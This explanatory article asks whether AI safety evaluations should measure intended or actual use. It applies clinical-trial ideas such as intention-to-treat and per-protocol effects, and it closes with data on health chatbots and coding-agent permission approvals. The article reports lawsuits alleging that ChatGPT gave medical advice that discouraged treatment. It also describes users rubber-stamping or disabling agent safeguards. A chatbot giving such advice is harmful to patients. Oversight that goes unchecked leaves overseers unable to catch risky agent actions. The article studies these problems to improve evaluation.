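# Should AI safety evaluations measure intended use or actual use?

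## What do intended use and actual use mean for an AI system?

An AI safety evaluation is a test that a developer, a government body or an outside researcher runs to estimate how much harm an AI system may cause. The test's designer must decide who will use the system in the test, and how. A system's protocol is the set of published conditions under which its developer says the system is safe: instructions, permitted users and purposes, required supervision, and safeguards that must stay switched on. Intended use is use that follows the protocol. Actual use is what the people who have access do with the system, including mistakes, neglect of the instructions and misuse, in the proportions in which they occur. A system can do well under one and badly under the other. Clinical researchers have argued about a similar gap since at least the 1960s, because patients often do not take a treatment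 as prescribed. Much of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

ChatGPT's health feature shows how actual use can differ from intended use. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 as a separate space inside its chatbot, where people could connect medical records and fitness apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the feature as supporting medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". If a health conversation began elsewhere in ChatGPT, the chatbot would suggest moving it into the protected space. Even so, early users held more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside that space, often because a question came up in the middle of something else, such as planning a meal (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). So in July OpenAI began allowing users to let ChatGPT draw on their connected records in any conversation. It still tells them to verify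 important information and to discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider.

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March. Of those who had asked an AI tool about their physical health in the past year, 58% (±6 percentage points) said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. For mental health, the figure was 42% (±8 points). The rest did not necessarily ignore an instruction to see a doctor, since the poll covers every AI tool and every kind of question, and many health questions don't need a doctor. But some of these users had little chance of following such an instruction. About one in five gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking an AI, and about as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

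"Is it safe?" therefore has two answers, one for people who describe the problem fully, treat the reply as background and take any decision to a doctor, and one for everybody who has the app, including people who mention half of their symptoms in passing and have no doctor. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) reported two lawsuits relevant to the second answer. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him. A Seattle family alleges that dangerous advice from the chatbot contributed to the death of a woman with epilepsy who had tapered off her medication. No court finding supports these allegations yet. If they are true, both people relied on ChatGPT for treatment decisions, which OpenAI had put outside the intended use.

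### The parts of an AI protocol

A medicine comes with a leaflet. The protocol of an AI system lies scattered over product pages, policies, contracts and default settings, and it has roughly these parts:

- Instructions and warnings to the user, such as OpenAI's advice to check with a provider.
- A usage policy, which bans some purposes and attaches conditions to others.
- Limits on who may use the product. OpenAI opened its health feature to logged-in users in the US aged 18 and over, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets extra rules for products that serve minors.
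- Human review. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a qualified person must meaningfully review a "high-risk" recommendation before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and that person must learn that AI produced it. Interpreting someone's symptoms to judge how urgent they are counts as high-risk. General explanation of how a condition works does not.
- Configuration by the deploying firm, meaning the business that builds a model into its own product. That firm decides what the model can access, what the interface looks like and whether a reviewer sits in between.

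Several parties can depart from the intended use, most obviously end users, though what users do is not always a departure. For example, ChatGPT asks permission by default before it uses connected medical records. A user who chooses "always allow" turns these prompts off, which removes a safeguard without breaking any rules.

Firms that deploy an AI system can also depart from its intended use, and their customers may never know. For example, a clinic breaks Anthropic's rule if its chatbot sends out triage advice that no qualified person has read, however careful the patient is with that advice.

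Developers can also make exceptions to their own restrictions. Anthropic reserves the right to tailor its restrictions for certain government customers and offers adjusted safeguards to vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) likewise allow case-by-case exceptions for approved partners. These exceptions don't seem to be breaches, since the developer writes the protocol and may rewrite it. But a safety result for the standard configuration may not hold for the version a particular customer has.

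### Three kinds of use, and what each test measures

Besides intended and actual use, safety also involves worst-case use, in which someone skilled and persistent tries to get the most harmful result. Actual use includes use by such people, but they may be a tiny share of users. Much of the harm in actual use comes from people who don't mean to cause any.

Evaluators' usual tests correspond only roughly to these three kinds of use. A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a rule for scoring the replies. OpenAI's HealthBench, for instance, scores answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. No user takes part, the test's author supplies all the information, and only the reply is scored. A good score is therefore evidence about intended use only if a real person would have supplied the same information and acted sensibly on the answer. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant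 Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study in which that condition was not met. A language model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own, but its accuracy dropped sharply when real people described the symptoms. Some left out information, and some misread the first reply.

Tests without users can still uncover danger. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave ChatGPT Health written cases and concluded that it may fail to send people to emergency care in a significant number of serious ones, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). This result did not depend on misuse, so a system may be unsafe even when people use it as intended.

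Some evaluators consider how an imagined user might respond when they score a reply. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), a safety rating depends on how a reader might interpret a reply and what they might then do or fail to do, even when every fact in the reply is correct. This is closer to measuring actual use than checking accuracy is, but the evaluators are still guessing how the reader would behave.

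In a red-team exercise, testers try to make the system do harm. This measures the worst use these testers could achieve in the time they had, so the true worst case may be worse. It doesn't measure how often anyone will try the attacks that succeed. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues more broadly that red-teaming and most other safety tests probe the model in isolation, although real safety depends on who is using it and why. Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that automated red-teaming also removes human variability by using fixed prompts, so it can miss harms that build up slowly, such as a growing reliance on the system.

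A user trial recruits people and observes what they do. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to have access to the AI or not, then compare how the groups fare. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out to standardise this method. Which kind of use a trial measures depends on its design. If the researchers train the participants and enforce the instructions, they measure something close to intended use. If they provide access and don't intervene, they measure actual use, to the extent that the participants resemble the product's eventual users. The guidelines list uneven compliance with instructions among the threats to a trial's validity, but it is a large part of what a trial of actual use is supposed to capture.

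*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already recommended tests of this last sort, which examine how different people actually use a system, because real use often deviates from intended use. OpenAI used most of the methods listed above on its health feature: a benchmark, testing by physicians, red-team exercises aimed at the connected records, and a limited release to early users. Only the limited release could have revealed the 70% figure.

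### Efficacy, effectiveness and two attitudes to trials

Medicine makes a similar distinction between efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under ideal conditions, and effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary practice. In *Making trials matter*, Treweek and Zwarenstein (2009) separate the question of whether an intervention can work from the question of whether it does work when used in normal practice.

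The distinction owes much to the French statisticians Schwartz and Lellouch (1967), who argued in *Explanatory and pragmatic attitudes in therapeutic trials* that most trials were badly formulated because they mixed up two problems. An explanatory trial aims to understand whether a strictly defined treatment has the effect that the theory predicts. A pragmatic trial aims to help people choose between treatments, so it resembles ordinary practice as closely as possible.

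*Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* retells an example that shows why testing whether a treatment can work differs from testing whether to choose it. Suppose that 30 days of chemotherapy may make a tumour more sensitive to radiotherapy. To find out whether it does, researchers should start radiotherapy on day 31 in both groups, so that the chemotherapy is the only difference between them. To find out which treatment to prefer, they should start radiotherapy at once in the group without chemotherapy, because no doctor who had decided against chemotherapy would make a patient wait a month. The two designs can give opposite results, since the chemotherapy may sensitise the tumour and still not be worth the delay. The same can happen in AI trials. Researchers who give one group a chatbot and a perfect description of the symptoms learn whether the model can help. To learn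 whether releasing it helps, they have to compare people who have the chatbot with people who do whatever they would otherwise have done.

The choice of participants matters as much as the timing. Treweek and Zwarenstein describe the case of rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx. One large trial excluded patients with recent cardiovascular events and followed the rest for eight months on average. Patients on rofecoxib had more cardiovascular events, but the accepted explanation was that the comparison drug protected the heart. The risk became undeniable only when a longer trial admitted patients at higher risk, and the drug then left the market. Treweek and Zwarenstein think a more pragmatic first trial would probably have changed the conclusion and spared many people exposure to the drug. They also stress that trials lie on a continuum, and few are purely pragmatic or purely explanatory.

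Each of the two attitudes corresponds to a different effect. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference in outcomes between the groups as assigned, whatever their members then did. The per-protocol effect is the difference in outcomes there would be if everyone followed the protocol. The next section explains how to estimate both effects, which is harder than it sounds for the per-protocol effect. Schwartz and Lellouch gave the reasoning behind the intention-to-treat effect early on. They argued that a pragmatic trial should include patients who give up a treatment in its analysis, because such patients are part of what happens when doctors prescribe it.

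### Where the analogy is loose

The largest difference is that an intention-to-treat effect compares two groups, while a harm rate under actual use may have no comparison group. In an invented example, 3 of every 1,000 people with a serious symptom and access to a chatbot delay urgent care. If 5 in 1,000 would have delayed without the chatbot, access prevents 2 delays per 1,000 people. If only 1 in 1,000 would have delayed, access causes 2 delays per 1,000. A developer who counts harmful conversations finds 3 in both cases. KFF's figures on cost and appointments suggest that the alternative to the chatbot is often no doctor at all. The lack of a comparison group matters much less for a harm that hardly anyone could cause without the system, because the rate without access is close to zero.

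Chatbot users also tend to depart from intended use in a different way than patients do. Patients who stray from a prescription often take less of the drug, which weakens both its benefit and its side effects. People who stray from a chatbot's protocol often rely on it more than the developer allows, which can itself cause harm. This is only a tendency, since patients also overdose and many people with access to a chatbot never open it.

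AI protocols are also often vague, and they change. In October 2025 OpenAI barred people from using ChatGPT for "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement" by a licensed professional. This caused enough confusion that the company told reporters it was not a new change to its terms, according to CTV News' *OpenAI updates policies so ChatGPT won't provide medical or legal advice*. The version in force since 20 November 2026 applies the rule to those "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. On a plain reading, a person who asked ChatGPT what dose to take would have broken the policy on 19 November but not on the 21st. Measured adherence would have risen overnight even if nobody had changed their behavior. Neither version defines appropriate involvement.

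A trial protocol also describes what the researchers tested, but a usage policy doesn't have to describe anything that was tested. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* presents such terms as a way for AI companies to protect themselves from claims, and a clause written for that purpose is weak evidence that anyone has checked how the system performs when people obey it.

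Finally, a drug trial usually concerns one condition, and the drug stays the same throughout. A general chatbot has no single purpose. The same person may follow the protocol when asking about a recipe and ignore it ten minutes later when asking about a lab result, so one adherence figure for the whole system means little. Schwartz and Waters criticise evaluators for reducing these varied uses to a single "use case". The product also keeps changing. *Principles and Guidelines* advises researchers to hold the model version fixed during a trial and to treat the result as evidence about that configuration only. *Pragmatic trials and implementation science* raises a milder form of this objection in medicine, arguing that pragmatic trials have no claim to wide applicability, however closely they imitate practice. With AI, practice can change within months, as it did when OpenAI stopped keeping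 its health feature separate.

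## What do clinical trials do when participants do not follow the protocol?

Almost every clinical trial has participants who stray from its protocol. *Nonadherence to treatment protocol in published randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2012) reviewed 100 trials from four leading medical journals and found that 98 reported some departure. Researchers can defensibly estimate either the intention-to-treat effect or the per-protocol effect. Many instead take the shortcut of dropping participants who strayed. Researchers used this kind of analysis in 46 of the reviewed trials, and often still called the result "intention to treat".

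### The effect of the offer and the effect of the treatment

Some notation helps here. Let $R$ be the group a person lands in (1 for the treatment, 0 for the comparison), $A$ what the person then takes, and $Y$ the outcome, say 1 for a heart attack within five years and 0 for none. A superscript marks a "what if": $Y^{r=1}$ is the outcome a person would have if assigned to the treatment, and $Y^{a=1}$ the outcome the person would have after actually taking it. $E$ is an average over everyone in the trial. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Presence of Noncompliance*, define the intention-to-treat effect as

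$$E[Y^{r=1}] - E[Y^{r=0}]$$

Each person is assigned to only one group, so researchers see only one of that person's two possible outcomes. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates the effect of being assigned the treatment, however many people skipped it.

Missing outcomes are a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues discuss a trial of early surgery for children with sleep apnoea, in which 53 of 453 children withdrew or lost contact before the final measurement. If those children were sicker than the ones who stayed, the comparison may be misleading, and the trial's data cannot rule that out. An AI trial has the same problem when people delete the app and stop answering questionnaires.

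For a treatment that people take once, the per-protocol effect is

$$E[Y^{a=1}] - E[Y^{a=0}]$$

The per-protocol effect compares a world in which everyone in the trial takes the treatment with a world in which nobody does. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* that it is the effect if everybody had adhered, including the people who in fact did not, and that it is commonly mistaken for the effect among those who adhered. The two effects differ whenever the treatment works differently in people who don't follow the protocol.

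The intention-to-treat effect is the effect of being assigned to a treatment. It shrinks as adherence falls, so people sometimes call it "biased towards the null". Hernán and colleagues reject the phrase because the smaller estimate is still correct for the effect of assignment. It is too small only when used as an estimate of the per-protocol effect.

For a treatment that lasts months, "everybody adhered" has no meaning until the protocol says what people should do when circumstances change. Hernán and colleagues give the example of a trial of semaglutide, a diabetes drug, in which the protocol tells patients to stop if they have serious side effects. A patient who stops for that reason has followed the protocol, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has broken it. Similarly, if a chatbot's instructions tell people with chest pain to stop typing and call an ambulance, someone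 who closes the app at that point has adhered, although a usage log would show only that they left.

Researchers who take a shortcut usually run one of two analyses. A naive per-protocol analysis keeps only the people who did as they were told in each group:

$$E[Y \mid R=1, A=1] - E[Y \mid R=0, A=0]$$

An as-treated analysis ignores the assignment and sorts people by what they took:

$$E[Y \mid A=1] - E[Y \mid A=0]$$

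The vertical bar means "among people for whom". Both formulas give the per-protocol effect if taking the treatment is unrelated to how a person would have fared anyway. Randomisation doesn't guarantee this, because researchers randomise who is offered the treatment, and people then decide whether to take it.

### A worked trial

In a hypothetical trial, researchers assign 1,000 people to a heart drug and 1,000 to no drug, and nobody in the control arm can get the drug. In each arm, 700 people would take the drug if assigned to it. Their risk of a heart attack is 7% without the drug and 5% with it. The other 300 would never take it. They are in worse health, and their risk is 17%.

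The control arm then has 49 heart attacks among the 700 and 51 among the 300, for a total of 100, or 10%. The drug arm has 35 and 51, for a total of 86, or 8.6%. The table shows the result of each analysis in percentage points. The last column shows the results for a drug that has no effect, so 7% of the 700 still have heart attacks.

| Analysis | Who is compared | Working drug | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
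| Intention-to-treat | All 1,000 against all 1,000 | 8.6 − 10.0 = −1.4 | 10.0 − 10.0 = 0 |
| Complier average causal effect | Intention-to-treat effect divided by 0.7 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Naive per-protocol | 700 takers against 1,000 controls | 5.0 − 10.0 = −5.0 | 7.0 − 10.0 = −3.0 |
| As-treated | 700 takers against 1,300 non-takers | 5.0 − 11.6 = −6.6 | 7.0 − 11.6 = −4.6 |

The naive analysis gives an estimate more than twice the true benefit, and it makes a useless drug appear to prevent 3 heart attacks per 100 people. It removes the 300 high-risk people from the drug arm but leaves their counterparts in the control arm, where researchers can't identify them because they were never offered the drug. The as-treated analysis is even worse because it counts the drug arm's 300 high-risk people with the control arm.

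A developer could easily make the same mistake with a symptom chatbot if people who ignore its instructions tend to be sicker or to have no doctor. The developer might find that people who follow the instructions come to harm half as often as people without the chatbot, but much of that gap could appear even if the chatbot had no effect.

### The effect among compliers

The complier average causal effect is the effect among people who take the treatment if and only if they are assigned to it, here the 700 compliers. The 300 never-takers have 51 heart attacks in each arm, so the difference of 14 heart attacks between the arms comes entirely from the compliers, and the effect among them is −14/700, or −2.0 percentage points. Equivalently, the intention-to-treat effect is 0.7 times the effect among compliers plus 0.3 times zero, so dividing it by 0.7 gives the same −2.0 points.

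This avoids any comparison between adherers and non-adherers, but it requires two assumptions besides randomisation. The first is that nobody does the opposite of what they were assigned, which holds automatically here because the control arm has no access. The second is that the assignment itself has no effect on people who don't take the treatment. That is plausible for a pill but less so for a chatbot, because someone who has one on their phone may put off finding a doctor even if they never open it. If that raised the never-takers' risk from 17% to 18%, the intention-to-treat effect would be −1.1 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 would give about −1.6 instead of −2.0.

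The effect among compliers is also not the per-protocol effect, which covers all 1,000 people. The trial can't show how the drug would affect the 300, because none of them took it. If it lowered their risk by 2 points too, the per-protocol effect would be −2.0. If it lowered their risk from 17% to about 12%, the same proportional drop as among compliers, the effect would be about −2.9. If frail people tolerated the drug badly and the risk among the 300 rose by 5 points, the effect would be +0.1, so full adherence would be slightly worse than not having the drug at all.

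*A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* (Dodd, White and Williamson, 2017) describes a trial that compared vitamin A with no treatment in 450 Indonesian villages. The distribution system missed 20% of the children who should have received the vitamin. Infant mortality fell by about 40% in the intention-to-treat analysis and by more than 70% among compliers. The investigators cared about the effect among compliers because the vitamin would later reach people in a common food, so the trial's distribution failures would not recur.

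Dividing by 0.8 would only turn 40% into 50%. The rest of the increase implies that the children whom the system missed had a much higher death rate, so the others started from a lower baseline. The same thing happens in the worked trial, where the relative reduction is 14% overall and 29% among compliers. The difference in death rates also weakens the case for using the figure to predict the food programme's effect, since fortified food would reach the missed children too, and the estimate doesn't cover them.

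### The Coronary Drug Project

The best-known evidence that participants who follow the protocol differ from those who don't comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that enrolled 8,341 male heart attack survivors between 1966 and 1969. One of the drugs it tested was clofibrate, which alters the fats in the blood. According to the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, 18.2% of the men on clofibrate died within five years, compared with 19.4% of those on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

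Among the men on clofibrate, however, mortality was 15.0% for those who took at least 80% of their pills and 24.6% for those who took fewer. The placebo group showed the same pattern, with mortality of 15.1% among good adherers and 28.2% among poor adherers. The investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded at the start of the trial, and the gap barely changed. The placebo is unlikely to have prevented 13 deaths per 100 men, so the clofibrate figures alone don't show that the drug worked in the men who took it.

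Other trials found similar results. In the Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study, mortality was 5.1% among good adherers to placebo and 22.0% among poor ones. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* cites a study in which adherence to placebo was associated with better outcomes for motor vehicle and workplace accidents. Good adherers may lead more careful lives. Illness may also cause poor adherence, since a patient who develops complications may stop taking his pills because of them and then die of the illness.

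The James Lind Library concluded, as most trialists had since 1980, that no established method can adjust for these differences and that intention-to-treat remains the safest analysis.

Comparing good adherers on clofibrate with good adherers on placebo gives 15.0% against 15.1%, which is no effect and probably the right answer. A naive per-protocol analysis would therefore not have misled in this case, because the control group also had a pill to take and skipped it about as often. Adherence is not always so similar between groups. The trial's high-dose oestrogen group, which had serious side effects, had twice as many non-adherers as the placebo group. An AI trial that compares a chatbot with no chatbot lacks this protection entirely, because people in the control group have no instructions to ignore.

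### Correcting for who adheres

Since 1980, statisticians have developed better ways to estimate the per-protocol effect. The most relevant here is inverse-probability weighting, which gives extra weight to participants who adhered even though similar participants usually didn't, so that they represent the ones who left.

Cole, Edwards and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a partly invented example in *Reducing Bias in Estimates of Per Protocol Treatment Effects*. They began with a real trial of weekly hormone injections to prevent preterm birth in 800 pregnant participants with HIV. Nearly everyone adhered, and the drug showed no effect, with a risk ratio (the risk on the drug divided by the risk on placebo) of 1.00. They then altered the adherence data so that 152 of the 186 people in the drug group with a short cervix, which doubles the risk of preterm birth, had broken the protocol,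 compared with only 95 of the other 614 participants.

Dropping everyone who broke the protocol now gives a risk ratio of 0.74, which makes a drug with no effect appear to prevent about a quarter of preterm births. The correction is to weight the remaining participants so that they also represent those who were dropped. Of the 186, 34 remain, so each counts as about 5.5 people. Of the other 614, 519 remain, so each counts as about 1.2. With weights of this kind, the risk ratio returns to 1.02. The confidence intervals are wide throughout (0.52 to 2.02 for the weighted result), so the example shows how the correction works but not how precise it is.

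Weighting worked because cervical length was the only factor that affected both adherence and the outcome, and the researchers had measured it. In a real trial, nobody can check that every such factor has been measured. *Interval-cohort designs and bias in the estimation of per-protocol effects* therefore treats per-protocol analyses as observational studies that use trial data. For a one-time treatment such as a single-dose vaccine, it's enough to adjust for participants' characteristics at the start. For a treatment that people take for years, the analysis must also adjust for later changes in their health, because those changes affect whether they continue.

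Weighting also requires that some people in each group follow the protocol. If all 186 people with a short cervix had broken it, no one would have been left to represent them. The 300 never-takers in the worked trial pose the same problem, as do chatbot users who have no doctor, if the protocol tells them to confirm the advice with one. These users cannot comply, and reweighting people who do have doctors will not show what would happen if they did.

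In *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, Murray and Hernán (2018) tested whether such methods could have resolved the original puzzle, using only the 2,787 men on placebo. If a placebo has no effect on death, any gap in mortality between men who adhered and men who did not that remains after adjustment is bias. In an earlier reanalysis, they had reduced the gap from 10.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.5 to 14.4) to 2.5 (−2.1 to 7.0).

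The new analysis classified each man as a good or poor adherer at the start and followed him through visits four months apart. If his adherence changed, he was dropped from the analysis at that visit. The men who remained were then reweighted using 39 facts recorded at the start and updates to most of them at each visit, such as new symptoms and other medicines. The gap between good and poor adherers was 0.01 points. Other versions of the model gave gaps between −0.7 and 4.5 points.

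This result is encouraging but imprecise. The interval around the 0.01 estimate runs from −12.2 to 13.2, so the new analysis can't exclude a gap as large as the one that first caused concern. The earlier reanalysis is better evidence because its interval does exclude the 10.9 points it started from. It's also unclear which improvement mattered most. In the new analysis, adjusting for the facts recorded at the start alone reduced the gap from 9.6 to 1.5, but a similar adjustment in 1980 had little effect. Better handling of missed visits and better models may have contributed as much as the data on how the men's health changed.

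AI evaluators could run a similar test even though there is no placebo chatbot. They could compare people who follow a chatbot's instructions with people who don't on an outcome the chatbot can't plausibly affect, such as road accidents. If the groups still differ on that outcome after adjustment, the adjustment is incomplete, and evaluators shouldn't trust the same method to measure medical harm.

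A trial must first define adherence. *Developing and evaluating per-protocol adherence definitions in a large pragmatic clinical trial* (Anand, Hau and colleagues, 2026) describes how much judgement this took in a comparison of two blood-pressure drugs, which followed 13,523 older patients through ordinary pharmacy records. The trial's protocol counted patients as adherent if they had received enough pills for 80% of their days in the study, but that rule overlooked long gaps and switches between the two drugs. The team settled on a stricter definition, under which patients were non-adherent if they had a gap of more than 90 days, switched drugs for more than 30 days, or stopped altogether. Only 60% of patients counted as adherent under this definition.

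The records did not show why patients stopped treatment, so the team counted every stop as a departure from the protocol, including any that a doctor had ordered for good reason. Hernán and colleagues warn against this confusion between stopping a treatment and breaking the protocol. Chatbot logs will usually not show why users departed from the instructions either. Cole and colleagues add that a trial has one intention-to-treat effect but as many per-protocol effects as there are definitions of a departure, and they recommend reporting several, from strict to lenient. A safety claim about people who "follow the instructions" should also be reported under several definitions, since a developer who can choose the definition afterwards can pick the one with the best result.

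### Five strategies for intercurrent events

Regulators and drug companies have tried to settle such questions before a trial starts. They agree on common rules through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which published an addendum to its statistical guideline, known as E9(R1), in 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued it as guidance in 2021 under the title *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*. Under this guidance, researchers should specify the estimand, the quantity the trial is meant to estimate, and then choose a method that estimates it. To do so, they must deal with intercurrent events, which occur after treatment begins and either change what later measurements mean or make them impossible. Examples include stopping the drug, switching to another one, or dying.

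The addendum lists five strategies, and a single trial may use different ones for different events. As an AI example, suppose a trial gives half of its participants a symptom chatbot and counts how many people reach hospital too late in an emergency over the following year. Users have instructions to confirm the chatbot's advice with a nurse. Some will skip the nurse, some will switch off a safeguard, and some will move to a rival chatbot.

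Under the treatment policy strategy, researchers count every late arrival, whatever the person did beforehand. This estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which for the chatbot is the effect of giving people access. The addendum describes the intercurrent event as irrelevant under this strategy and, a paragraph later, as part of the treatments being compared. Fletcher, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*, call this a contradiction, and the second description seems better. If a third of the users moved to a rival chatbot, the trial measured the effect of access to this chatbot while that rival was available, and the result may change if the rival does.

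Under a hypothetical strategy, researchers estimate what the outcomes would have been if the event had not occurred, for example if every user had called the nurse. The addendum requires them to describe the imagined situation. "If nobody had used a rival chatbot" could mean that rivals were unavailable or that nobody felt a need for them, and the two would lead to different results. Hernán and colleagues accept the strategy when people could carry out the plan, in which case it gives the per-protocol effect. They object to scenarios that can never occur, such as patients continuing to take a drug despite serious side effects. An AI equivalent would be a scenario in which every user reads and understands every warning.

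With a composite strategy, the event becomes part of the outcome. A drug trial might count stopping because of side effects as a treatment failure, and the chatbot trial might count switching off a safeguard as a failure alongside reaching hospital late. Hernán and colleagues see no conceptual problem with this, because it defines a different outcome. In practice, though, the combined figure can mostly reflect changes to settings rather than what happens in emergencies. If 10 users in 1,000 arrive late and 200 others switch off a safeguard without coming to harm, the failure rate will be about 21%, although only 1% of users arrived late.

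The while-on-treatment strategy uses only data from before the event. For the chatbot, researchers would stop counting harm once a user switched off the safeguard, much as a developer might count harm only in conversations inside a protected health space. Hernán and colleagues criticise this strategy most sharply. They argue that it describes an estimator, a way of handling data, without stating the quantity to be estimated. They infer that it would estimate the effect of a treatment that people continue regardless of side effects, under the implausible assumption that those who stop would have fared like those who continued.

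This criticism may go slightly too far. *tteICE* (Deng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for such analyses, defines a quantity for this strategy, the difference between the groups in the probability that the outcome happens before any intercurrent event. The FDA guidance mentions a use for it, measuring the risk of an adverse reaction while a patient is still exposed to the drug. But Deng and colleagues also find it hard to interpret if the treatment affects how soon the intercurrent event occurs. Suppose two chatbots cause the same harm each month while their safeguards are on, but users switch off the safeguards after one month with the first and after ten with the second. Over ten months, the first would look about ten times safer, because harm is no longer counted once the safeguards are off.

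The principal stratum strategy restricts the question to one type of person, defined by what they would do under each assignment, as the complier average causal effect does. For the chatbot, researchers might ask about people who would call the nurse whenever the chatbot told them to. The addendum warns against confusing this group with the users who did call, since comparing people by what they did brings back the naive analysis. Hernán and colleagues object that nobody can identify such people in advance, so a decision-maker cannot direct a treatment to them. Likewise, a developer can limit a release to adults or to nurses, but not to people who would follow the instructions. The vitamin A trial shows that such an estimate can still indicate how well something works, even if it describes a group that no programme could select.

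These objections reflect a disagreement about where to start. Under E9(R1), researchers list the things that might go wrong and then choose a strategy for each. Hernán and colleagues want researchers to start by writing the protocol of the trial that would answer their question, an approach called the target trial framework, which Hernán helped to develop. The protocol sets out who is eligible, what exactly people should do and when they may stop, and which outcome counts. Researchers need these details to tell whether a given event is a departure from the protocol. E9(R1) already makes part of this criticism. It also questions the value of asking what would happen if patients continued treatment through serious side effects, and it acknowledges that principal stratum analyses usually need strong assumptions.

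In practice, regulators still tend to favour treatment policy. Fletcher and colleagues, members of an industry-sponsored working group on the addendum, report that some companies had to use it even where the regulator's own clinical guidance called for a different strategy. One reason, according to the FDA guidance, is that a treatment policy estimate may be reliable when researchers can't agree on a sound method for estimating the quantity they would prefer. The guidance recommends reporting the preferred quantity as well, with its limitations.

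According to the guidance, dropping everyone who broke the protocol, as 46 of the 100 reviewed trials did, may not correspond to any relevant estimand. The reviewed trials date from 2008, but Cole and colleagues list seven trials published in 2022 and 2023 that still reported per-protocol results without adjustment. In one of them, a tuberculosis trial, a new drug combination reduced bad outcomes by 30 percentage points in the intention-to-treat analysis but by only 9 in the per-protocol analysis. That trial counted stopping treatment as a bad outcome, so dropping the people who stopped probably hid much of the benefit.

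## How often are AI systems used outside their instructions?

Drug trials can count pills to check whether patients follow instructions. The nearest equivalent for AI is the log of a coding agent, a language model that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for the user's approval before it ran a command or modified a file, and the logs record how users answered. The evidence on other departures from instructions is thinner, consisting of surveys of children and patients and a few incidents that developers have disclosed about themselves.

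### Approving what a coding agent does

Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve requests without considering them. The figure is weak evidence of this on its own, because most commands are harmless and an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automated reviewer for its own agent, Codex, approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

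Testing whether people read requests requires including one they should refuse. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Developers working on their own code may refuse more often, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. But people usually take more care when they know they are in a study.

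Many users turn off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that turns them all off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, one that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write in Python. Trębacz and colleagues found the same rule among a "sizable minority" of users in OpenAI's internal traffic, so people who work at an AI developer use it too. These settings are permitted, as is ChatGPT's "always allow" option, but Anthropic describes turning off every request as unsafe in most situations.

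Users also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

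That is probably true, but most interventions seem to concern the quality of the work. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 203 coding-agent users. Of these, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

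In the same survey, 64% said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for letting it use the internet or outside tools. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Both samples consist of volunteers describing their own habits, and they may unintentionally overstate how careful they are. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), based on interviews with 12 people about everyday AI use, found that users often don't notice lapses in oversight.

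Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. The most worrying figure comes from the 65 respondents in Wu and colleagues' study who work on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. These developers reported approving without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action.

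### Children below the minimum age

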